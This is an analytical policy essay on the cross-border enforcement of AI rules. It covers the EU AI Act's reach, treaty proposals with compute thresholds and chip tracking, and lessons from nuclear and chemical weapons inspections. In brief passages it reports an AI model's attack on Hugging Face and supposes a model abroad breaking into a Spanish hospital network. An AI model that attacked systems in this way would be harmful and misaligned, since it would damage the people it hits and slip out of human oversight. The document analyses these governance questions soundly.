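Refusing a product can also hurt the country that refuses it. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found torn-up quality records at an Indian factory owned by Intas, which made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a basic cancer drug. Intas stopped production, American hospitals ran short, and the FDA had to allow imports of a Chinese version it had not approved. A government whose hospitals or banks rely on one foreign AI model would face the same problem if it wanted to block that model.

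### Small parcels from online marketplaces

Import control works best with large shipments and an established importer. When a container holds thousands of identical toy trains, one check covers them all. A parcel that a Chinese seller posts to a family in Belgium holds one or two items, and there may be no European company responsible for it.

In 2025 the EU admitted nearly 6 billion items, up from 1.5 billion in 2022, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*. Officials checked 387,588 of them, or about one in 15,000, and refused 58,391. If only 1 per cent of the items had been unsafe, customs would have stopped about one in a thousand of those roughly 60 million unsafe items.

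The true share is probably much higher. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) describes an operation in which more than half of 20,000 toys and small electronic goods broke EU rules. Laboratories found 84 per cent of the items they tested dangerous, though this figure overstates the problem if inspectors sent them the most suspicious items. The Toy Association (2026), which represents the American toy industry, had a laboratory test dozens of toys from the marketplaces Temu and Shein and reported that 67 per cent failed at least one mandatory safety test. The association has an interest in the result because its members compete with these sellers, but the European operation also found high failure rates.

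Naming a responsible person does not guarantee compliance. Capital's *Temu, Shein, AliExpress și Amazon, vizate de controale* cites recent checks in which the EU representative accepted responsibility and met its obligations in only 22 per cent of cases. Enforcement also varies between countries. The Brussels Times' *Surging imports overwhelm EU customs as safety checks hit record low* reports that the best-performing member state found bad goods at 384 times the rate of the worst. Goods move freely once inside the EU, so a seller only has to get them through the country with the weakest checks.

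Governments are now trying to make someone responsible for each parcel. The American filing duty applies to shipments of any size, and PPAI, a trade association for promotional products, says the duty has covered goods sent by post since 22 October 2026. The EU plans to make online platforms and sellers the official importers of what they sell. This could help a great deal, because four companies (Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon) account for more than 90 per cent of small parcels entering the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*.

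### Cooperation between governments

Governments can do more if they work together. Their arrangements range from loose trade rules to treaties that ban products altogether.

| Arrangement | What states agree to do | Who enforces it | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers | Avoid product rules that discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary | Other members, by bringing a complaint | If it loses and does not comply, the complaining states may raise tariffs on its goods |
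| Mutual recognition | Accept a partner's test results or inspections | Each partner | The other side does its own checks |
| 1958 UN vehicle agreement | Accept one another's approvals under shared regulations | National approval authorities | It stays outside, and its carmakers need a member's approval to sell there |
| International aviation audits | Let auditors examine how it supervises its airlines | A UN agency publishes the results but cannot impose penalties | Other states may restrict its airlines |
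| EU list of banned airlines | Nothing, because the EU acts alone | The Commission and member states | Its airlines cannot fly to the EU |
| Montreal Protocol | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Each government, under review by the other parties | Members restrict trade in those chemicals with it |
| Minamata Convention | Stop making and trading listed products that contain mercury | Each government; a committee can only make recommendations | It can go on making them but cannot lawfully sell them to members |

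The WTO agreement limits the safety rules countries can adopt but sets no minimum standard. In 2015 the WTO allowed Canada and Mexico to impose tariffs on about $1 billion of American goods a year because US country-of-origin labelling rules for meat had disadvantaged their livestock. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within days. But the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A losing state can now often avoid a final ruling by appealing. The agreement also covers only goods, and a hosted chatbot is probably a service.

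Mutual recognition saves work where regulators already trust each other. The FDA and its EU counterparts accept each other's inspections of many drug factories, which leaves the FDA more time to inspect factories in countries such as India and China.

Under the 1958 vehicle agreement, a headlamp approved in the Netherlands carries the mark E4, and every country that applies the same regulation must accept it. A country that finds a faulty product can notify the Dutch authority and stop sales until the maker corrects the fault. Since 2021 one of the agreement's regulations has covered how carmakers manage software updates, so the agreement already covers products that change after sale. The United States has not joined, largely because its carmakers certify their own vehicles.

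Cooperation is stronger in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, checks whether each government supervises its airlines properly, and other governments can act on what it finds. The United States also makes its own assessments. It downgraded Mexico's aviation authority in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. The EU could not stop flights within Indonesia, but its ban gave the Indonesian government a strong reason to improve its supervision, which also protected passengers who never flew to Europe.

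### Two treaties that ban products

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires governments to limit what their own factories make, as well as to control imports. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later they also had to ban exports of the chemicals to those countries, and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

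Staying outside therefore meant losing customers and suppliers. A fund paid for by richer members also helped developing countries switch to substitutes. Every UN member state has now joined. Members that miss their targets usually get help first. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories that made them.

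Governments still have to police their own companies. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

The Minamata Convention, in force since 2017, is named after a Japanese city where a chemical company's mercury waste poisoned thousands of people. Members must ban the manufacture, import and export of listed mercury products after set phase-out dates. The first bans, in 2020, covered many batteries, thermometers and cosmetics, though members could register temporary exemptions. Members have since added most fluorescent lamps to the list, with deadlines up to 2027. The treaty has no penalties comparable to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. It has depended more on cheap substitutes, such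 as LED lamps and digital thermometers, which leave countries with little to gain by refusing the bans.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches abroad

The EU AI Act treats a foreign developer much as EU law treats a foreign toymaker. Its duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU to keep the technical documents and answer the AI Office's questions. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

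The Commission first used its powers over foreign developers soon after it gained them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said roughly ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and roughly twenty companies received questions about copyright (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies (dpa's *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

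According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor it after release, what access they give to outside evaluators, and whether they follow those evaluators' advice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

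If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The threat of fines and restrictions should influence OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn money from European customers, but it is much weaker against a company with no European office or income. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, roughly €100 million in total. Clearview, which says it has no office or customers in the EU, disputes their jurisdiction and has apparently paid almost nothing.

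Blocking a foreign company's service is easier than collecting a fine from it, but a block doesn't cut off all access. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the company said European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open weights from other websites.

A large market's rules can also influence what companies do elsewhere. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists this "Brussels Effect" among the ways one government's rules can shape AI abroad. A carmaker may build every car to the strictest standard because a separate production line costs too much. AI developers can offer different products in different markets more cheaply. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from the EU, citing uncertainty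 about European regulation. It released them elsewhere, and withholding them from the EU did not make them safer.

### American states and foreign developers

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois also apply to developers based elsewhere, but a state has no customs service and would struggle to keep a foreign model out. Montana tried to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2023. A federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect, finding that it probably violated free speech and intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs.

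Congress has more room to act. In 2024 it passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The law worked through companies within American reach by threatening app stores and hosting firms with large fines if they continued to carry the app. Officials could restrict a foreign AI service in the same way, but the restriction would depend on the government's willingness to enforce it. The president postponed enforcement of the TikTok law for months.

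States have more leverage over companies that want to sell to their residents. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023, so California can keep an Iowa farm's pork off its market because of how the farm houses its sows.

Market access can also give a government some control over a developer's internal use of unreleased models, as long as the developer has something else to sell there. The government could require any company that sells AI in its territory to contain its tests properly everywhere, including tests of models it has not released. The FDA already sets similar conditions for foreign drug factories.

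### A model that is never sold

Virkkunen told dpa that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should of course not put it on the market. That advice makes sense for toys, but at least one of the models in the July attack on Hugging Face was not on the market.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were involved in the summer's incidents or whether they were available in the EU. The answer affects the Commission's legal powers, because the AI Act usually does not cover in-house models. The Act does cover some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so a European employer cannot avoid the rules by having an AI system abroad screen job applicants. This provision probably does not cover an attack on a European company's computers.

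If a developer with no European customers ran a model in a data centre abroad, and the model broke into a hospital network in Spain, Spanish officials would have no shipment to refuse and no importer to fine. They could ban the model from sale, as they might block an import, but the ban would change nothing because the developer has no customers there. They could treat the attack as a crime, as they would if a person had done it, but arresting suspects or switching off the computers would normally require help from the country where the model runs.

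Air pollution raises the same difficulty. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Refusing Canadian lead at the border might have put pressure on the smelter's owner, but it would not have stopped the smoke. The two governments took the dispute to a tribunal, which had power over Canada only because Canada had accepted it. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and the smelter to limit its emissions.

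Singapore has tried to act alone against smoke from land that companies or farmers burn in Indonesia. Since 2014, its law has made companies liable for fires abroad that pollute its air. After severe smoke in 2015, Singapore demanded information from several Indonesian companies, but Indonesia objected and Singapore has apparently convicted none of them. Meanwhile, some Singaporean supermarkets stopped selling paper products from a company under investigation. This put pressure on the company because it wanted Singaporean customers, but it would not have worked against a company that sold nothing there.

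Epidemics also cross borders without a sale. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can ask a government about reports from other sources, but it cannot enter a country without permission or fine one that hides an outbreak. The current rules date from 2005, after China took about three months to report the first cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that reached more than two dozen countries.

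Health officials can slow some diseases by testing or quarantining travellers, but an AI agent's attack can cross a border in a fraction of a second, hidden among ordinary internet traffic. Better defences would help, though stopping the attack at its source depends on the government of the country where the model runs.

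## Whether global limits on AI development need a new kind of enforcement

No treaty yet obliges a government to stop a dangerous training run within its borders. Several researchers have drafted agreements that would, with inspectors to check that each country complies. Critics say that such agreements could work only under something like a world government.

### Treaty thresholds and audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models freely below a compute threshold. Above it, government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would test each model at intervals during its development and could examine its inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's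 security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members.

The institutes would also set the threshold. The earlier proposals the paper reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Testing is the weaker part of the scheme, because the British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. An audit could therefore give good reason to pause a model but only weak reason to let it continue.

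*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a ban instead. The draft agreement would forbid new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, low enough to cover a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took roughly 4×10^24 operations to train. The ban might last for decades.

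### Tracking chips and data centres

Outsiders can't easily see a training run, but a large one needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated industry. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Under MIRI's draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster does 1.6×10^16, and the time it needs to reach the monitored threshold is:

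10^22 ÷ (1.6×10^16) ≈ 600,000 seconds, or about a week

Reaching the banned threshold would take a hundred times as long, about two years. The limit therefore leaves a fair margin against secret training on a single small cluster, but not against someone who links many such clusters.

Governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own. Scher and colleagues suggest looking for them through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

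*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into AI chips. Each chip would carry a licence for a set number of operations. Once it had used them, it would slow down or stop until an authority renewed the licence. Manufacturers could add a simple version through a software update within about a year, but a well-funded owner might get round it. A tamper-proof version needs several years of research. An owner could also split one large training run into many small ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that widely separated chips can train a model together with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them.

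Belfield proposes enforcement through trade restrictions similar to those in the Montreal Protocol. An international AI agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This threat would work well against most countries but poorly against China, which makes some of its own AI chips. It would have almost no effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

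| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a threshold, if tests show unacceptable risk | Safety institutes and private auditors; perhaps international inspectors | The country concerned halts development |
| Scher and colleagues | All training above 10^24 operations, and some research | The US, China and other members, with inspectors at data centres | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption of the project |
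| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip production, sales and use | Auditors, with a global chip registry | Chips shut down; authorities fine owners or seize chips |
| Belfield | Training outside certified national rules | An international AI agency | The country loses access to imported chips |

### Limits on research

Unlike most of the other proposals, the MIRI draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine its compute thresholds. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

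Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only approved methods. According to the draft, this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops the idea but deliberately leaves open which research the treaty should forbid. That may be the hardest thing to negotiate, since a method that trains a better medical model may also train a better general one.

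### Where governments stood in late 2026

The talks between Washington and Beijing are much more modest. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

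In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences. He later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

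These accounts mention no training limits or inspections. An incident channel is still worth having because each side benefits even if it distrusts the other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes this case for small, self-enforcing restraints in general. It also argues that countries such as Australia can help write standards but cannot enforce a pause.

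Calls for more controls on AI development have multiplied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026). The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against these calls, reports that the writer Sebastian Mallaby wants an AI equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development or face action in the Senate. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

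Most campaigners know that a law in one country would not limit AI development globally. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined supporter complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause, which almost nobody wants. PauseAI, the largest campaign group, mainly asks for a treaty that includes China.

### Hanson's argument about world government

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in September 2026 that strong global rules on AI would keep expanding until they needed a world government. His reasoning runs as follows:

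1. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. More countries and companies can therefore afford AI of a given power each year, and a rule that covers all of them has to keep widening.
2. AI has no clear border with other software, and regulators tend to extend their remit. An AI agency could end up overseeing most software and hardware.
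3. Global regulators have had only weak powers. They can scold a government or nudge it, but they can't force it to comply.
4. Effective AI rules would have to bind many unwilling countries, so they would amount to world government.

He accepts that a bad enough danger could justify even unreliable and damaging remedies. He doubts that a pause would be short, because he sees no sign that researchers are close to solving the problem of control.

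The numbers in the first step are striking. Over three years, a cost of $1 billion would fall to:

- $1 billion ÷ 10³ = $1 million, at tenfold a year
- $1 billion ÷ 3³ ≈ $37 million, at threefold a year

A few dozen companies and governments might spend $1 billion on AI. Many universities could raise $37 million for something they badly wanted, and a small business could borrow $1 million.

But Hanson's figure measures the cost of answers, while most treaty proposals limit training. A developer may spend more on training to make each answer cheaper, for instance by using a large model's outputs to train a small one. His figure matters most once a powerful model exists and other people can get hold of it. Scher and colleagues make a related point when they urge governments to act early. A treaty that came too late, they argue, would also have to control how people use models, which would be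 more invasive.

For training, the threefold estimate is the better guide, although cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. Even at that rate, a result that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then achieve it without approval under the treaty. To keep pace, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years. Scher and colleagues admit that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and say that monitoring them would be morally undesirable. They therefore accept a slower version of Hanson's first step. The whole treaty depends on their ban on research, which is meant to stop training requirements from falling.

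Hanson also considers rules that apply only to the most powerful models of the day and release older types from control. He thinks the scope of these rules would still grow quickly if they held back the leaders, because others would catch up. This is a serious problem for a ban but a smaller one for the conditional treaty, which lets developers that pass their audits keep moving ahead.

His second step is partly right. A rule based on computation excludes spreadsheets and most other programs, but a leading scientific supercomputer does more than 10^18 operations a second and passes 10^22 in under three hours, so inspectors would have to tell a climate simulation from an AI training run. Chemical weapons law faces a similar overlap. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The law bans it as a weapon but allows its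 industrial use. Inspectors visit some of the plants that make it, but they have not gained authority over the whole chemical industry as a result. Regulators do not always grow, either; the CPSC's staff is shrinking.

### Belrose and Manheim on the risk of tyranny

In September 2023, Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, and David Manheim, a policy researcher, debated whether an enforced pause would itself be dangerous. Belrose thought international rules would very probably fail to stop people from building large models. If the rules did work, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40 per cent. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI with the goals people intend at only 1–2 per cent, so the risk of tyranny weighed most in her assessment of an enforced global pause.

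Manheim objected that Belrose had not said whether she meant enforcement by a new body above all states, with military powers to stop chip production, or by a standard treaty under which members inspect one another. Belrose replied that her estimate allowed for both, but that a pause would very likely need global governance, and that most of the risk came from that governance.

Her figure therefore depends mainly on her belief that an ordinary treaty would not be enough. Someone who thinks inspections could work might put the risk of tyranny at, say, 3 per cent. If that person also put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent, as Scher and colleagues say many people do, the comparison would favour the treaty. Neither Belrose nor Manheim gave a calculation for the tyranny estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could make a reliable one.

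They also disagreed about the harm a failed treaty could do. Manheim thought that failed treaties rarely do harm, and he could not think of many that had backfired. Belrose's essay describes one way an AI pause might backfire. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after a decade, and lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI abilities. MIRI's draft tracks chips but lets the industry keep making them, so it does not remove this danger.

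In *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim (2023) asked every country to pass a law that would, from 2025, ban systems larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed them. That body could reject applications. National police and courts would enforce its decisions, so it would not need an army. The plan still went further than a standard treaty, because no nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorate has a comparable power to license civilian projects.

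Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the treaty's tools, such as tracking researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its makers.

### What nuclear inspectors have found and missed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check. Its inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice if a country diverts enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium.

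For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency looked mainly at what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium, based partly at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had visited regularly. An additional agreement from 1997 gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, but countries can decline to sign it. The agency also did not detect a reactor that Syria was building until after Israel bombed it in 2007.

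Inspectors have caught cheating as well. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency reported the case to the UN Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

Inspectors would find AI limits easier to check than nuclear limits in some ways and harder in others. A large data centre draws so much electricity that it is difficult to hide. However, an operator can delete the records of a training run in minutes, whereas uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later. A country that already has the chips could also break an AI treaty within weeks or months, while building an enrichment plant takes years.

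Belfield defends the agency against critics who call it a failure or say software is too intangible for its methods. He replies that most assessments of it are favourable and that training AI depends on enormous physical equipment. The agency's powers started narrow and grew gradually, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Belfield also thinks the main governments largely agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. Even if they do, Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest they do not yet agree on what to do about it.

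The comparison's larger weakness is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept these inspections. Both have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors, but an AI treaty would need inspections in those two countries before any others.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is closer in that respect. For 13 years, it let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors live beside an American one in Utah, to check what left the gates. China was not a party to it. New START, the last treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases, expired in February 2026, and the inspections had stopped in 2020.

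### What chemical weapons inspectors have found and missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention has imposed the same duties on all its members, including the United States, China and Russia, since 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total, with the last destroyed in Kentucky in 2023. Inspectors also make roughly 200 visits a year to ordinary chemical plants, many of them owned by private companies. Inspections of commercial data centres in America and China would therefore have a precedent.

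A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site. The accused country may protect unrelated secrets, but it may not refuse the inspection and must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. That would be ample time to delete an AI model. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. American law allows the president to refuse one on grounds of national security, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's ban on refusals.

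These inspectors have missed programmes too. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. The following March someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But in 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

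Belrose thinks we can learn little about AI from the chemical weapons ban, because advanced AI would be far more useful than poison gas. This is probably her strongest argument. Armies gave up a weapon of limited value to them, whereas governments would have to give up economic growth and military advantage under an AI treaty. Even if inspectors can reassure a country that its rivals are complying, it may still not want the agreement.

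### Who acts on a breach

Neither organisation can punish a country by force. Each can suspend some of a member's rights and report it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. Russia did so in November 2017 by vetoing the renewal of the team that had just blamed Syria for the sarin attack.

The UN Security Council has sometimes acted, as when it imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 after the IAEA reported the country to it. States have also acted without the Council. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites there later that month. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, so the agency knew less after the attacks than before.

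An AI treaty would work in much the same way. The United States and China both hold vetoes, so the UN Security Council could not punish either of them. If one cheated, the other could leave the treaty, restrict trade or resume its own training. MIRI's draft reflects this by putting a council led by those two countries in charge and letting each collect its own evidence. Members would first impose sanctions on smaller countries that cheated, and could then disrupt their projects by other means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat would be dangerous, but it has precedents in the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran.

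### Three separate claims of novelty

People who call global AI limits unprecedented may mean that the limits go beyond product law, arms control or anything states have accepted. The evidence on these claims differs for each part of the proposals.

| Part of the proposals | Precedent in product law | Precedent in arms control | Have states accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on what countries may build | Montreal Protocol limits on production | Limits on missiles and warheads | Yes |
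| A record of every important chip | Batch labels and import filings, which are much looser | Accounts of nuclear material | Yes, for nuclear material |
| Foreign inspectors at private sites | FDA visits to foreign drug factories | OPCW visits to chemical plants | Yes, including the US and China |
| Constant monitoring of civilian computing | None | Cameras and seals at nuclear plants | Not for computing |
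| Limits on civilian research | Narrow rules on risky experiments | Bans on developing weapons; nuclear secrecy | Not for a technology this widely used |
| A body that can force a great power to comply | None | None | No |

The claim about product law is largely correct. The FDA can enter a Chinese factory because its owner wants to sell to Americans, and the Montreal Protocol restricts a short list of chemicals that had substitutes. Product law does not let foreign inspectors monitor equipment that a company uses only in its own country, so supporters of a global ban cannot fairly say they want AI treated like toys or medicines.

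In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher calls the treaty's measures "not totally unprecedented". Arms control supports this claim for caps, records and inspections, but less convincingly for restrictions on research. American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, and in 1979 a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Machine learning has far more practitioners and peaceful uses than bomb design, so secrecy would be harder to keep.

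The broadest claim, that the limits exceed anything states have accepted, is false for most entries in the table. Hanson also understates what some countries have agreed to. Since 1958, a European treaty, Euratom, has made the Community the legal owner of its members' civilian fissile material and given its inspectors a right of access to places, data and people. The Community can also put a company that seriously breaks the rules under outside administration. These are real powers over private industry, but they are regional, don't cover military material and developed among friendly governments.

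States have rejected the last item in the table. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, under which no country could veto punishments. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and no later treaty has given an international body the power to coerce a superpower.

Whether global limits on AI need a new kind of enforcement depends on how many people could build a dangerous model. While only a few companies in two countries can do it, those countries could monitor each other and put pressure on the rest, as the nuclear powers have done. That arrangement would be unequal, and smaller countries might resent it, but it would not be a world government. If a few ordinary chips became enough, inspectors would have to search offices and homes in every country, even where governments objected.
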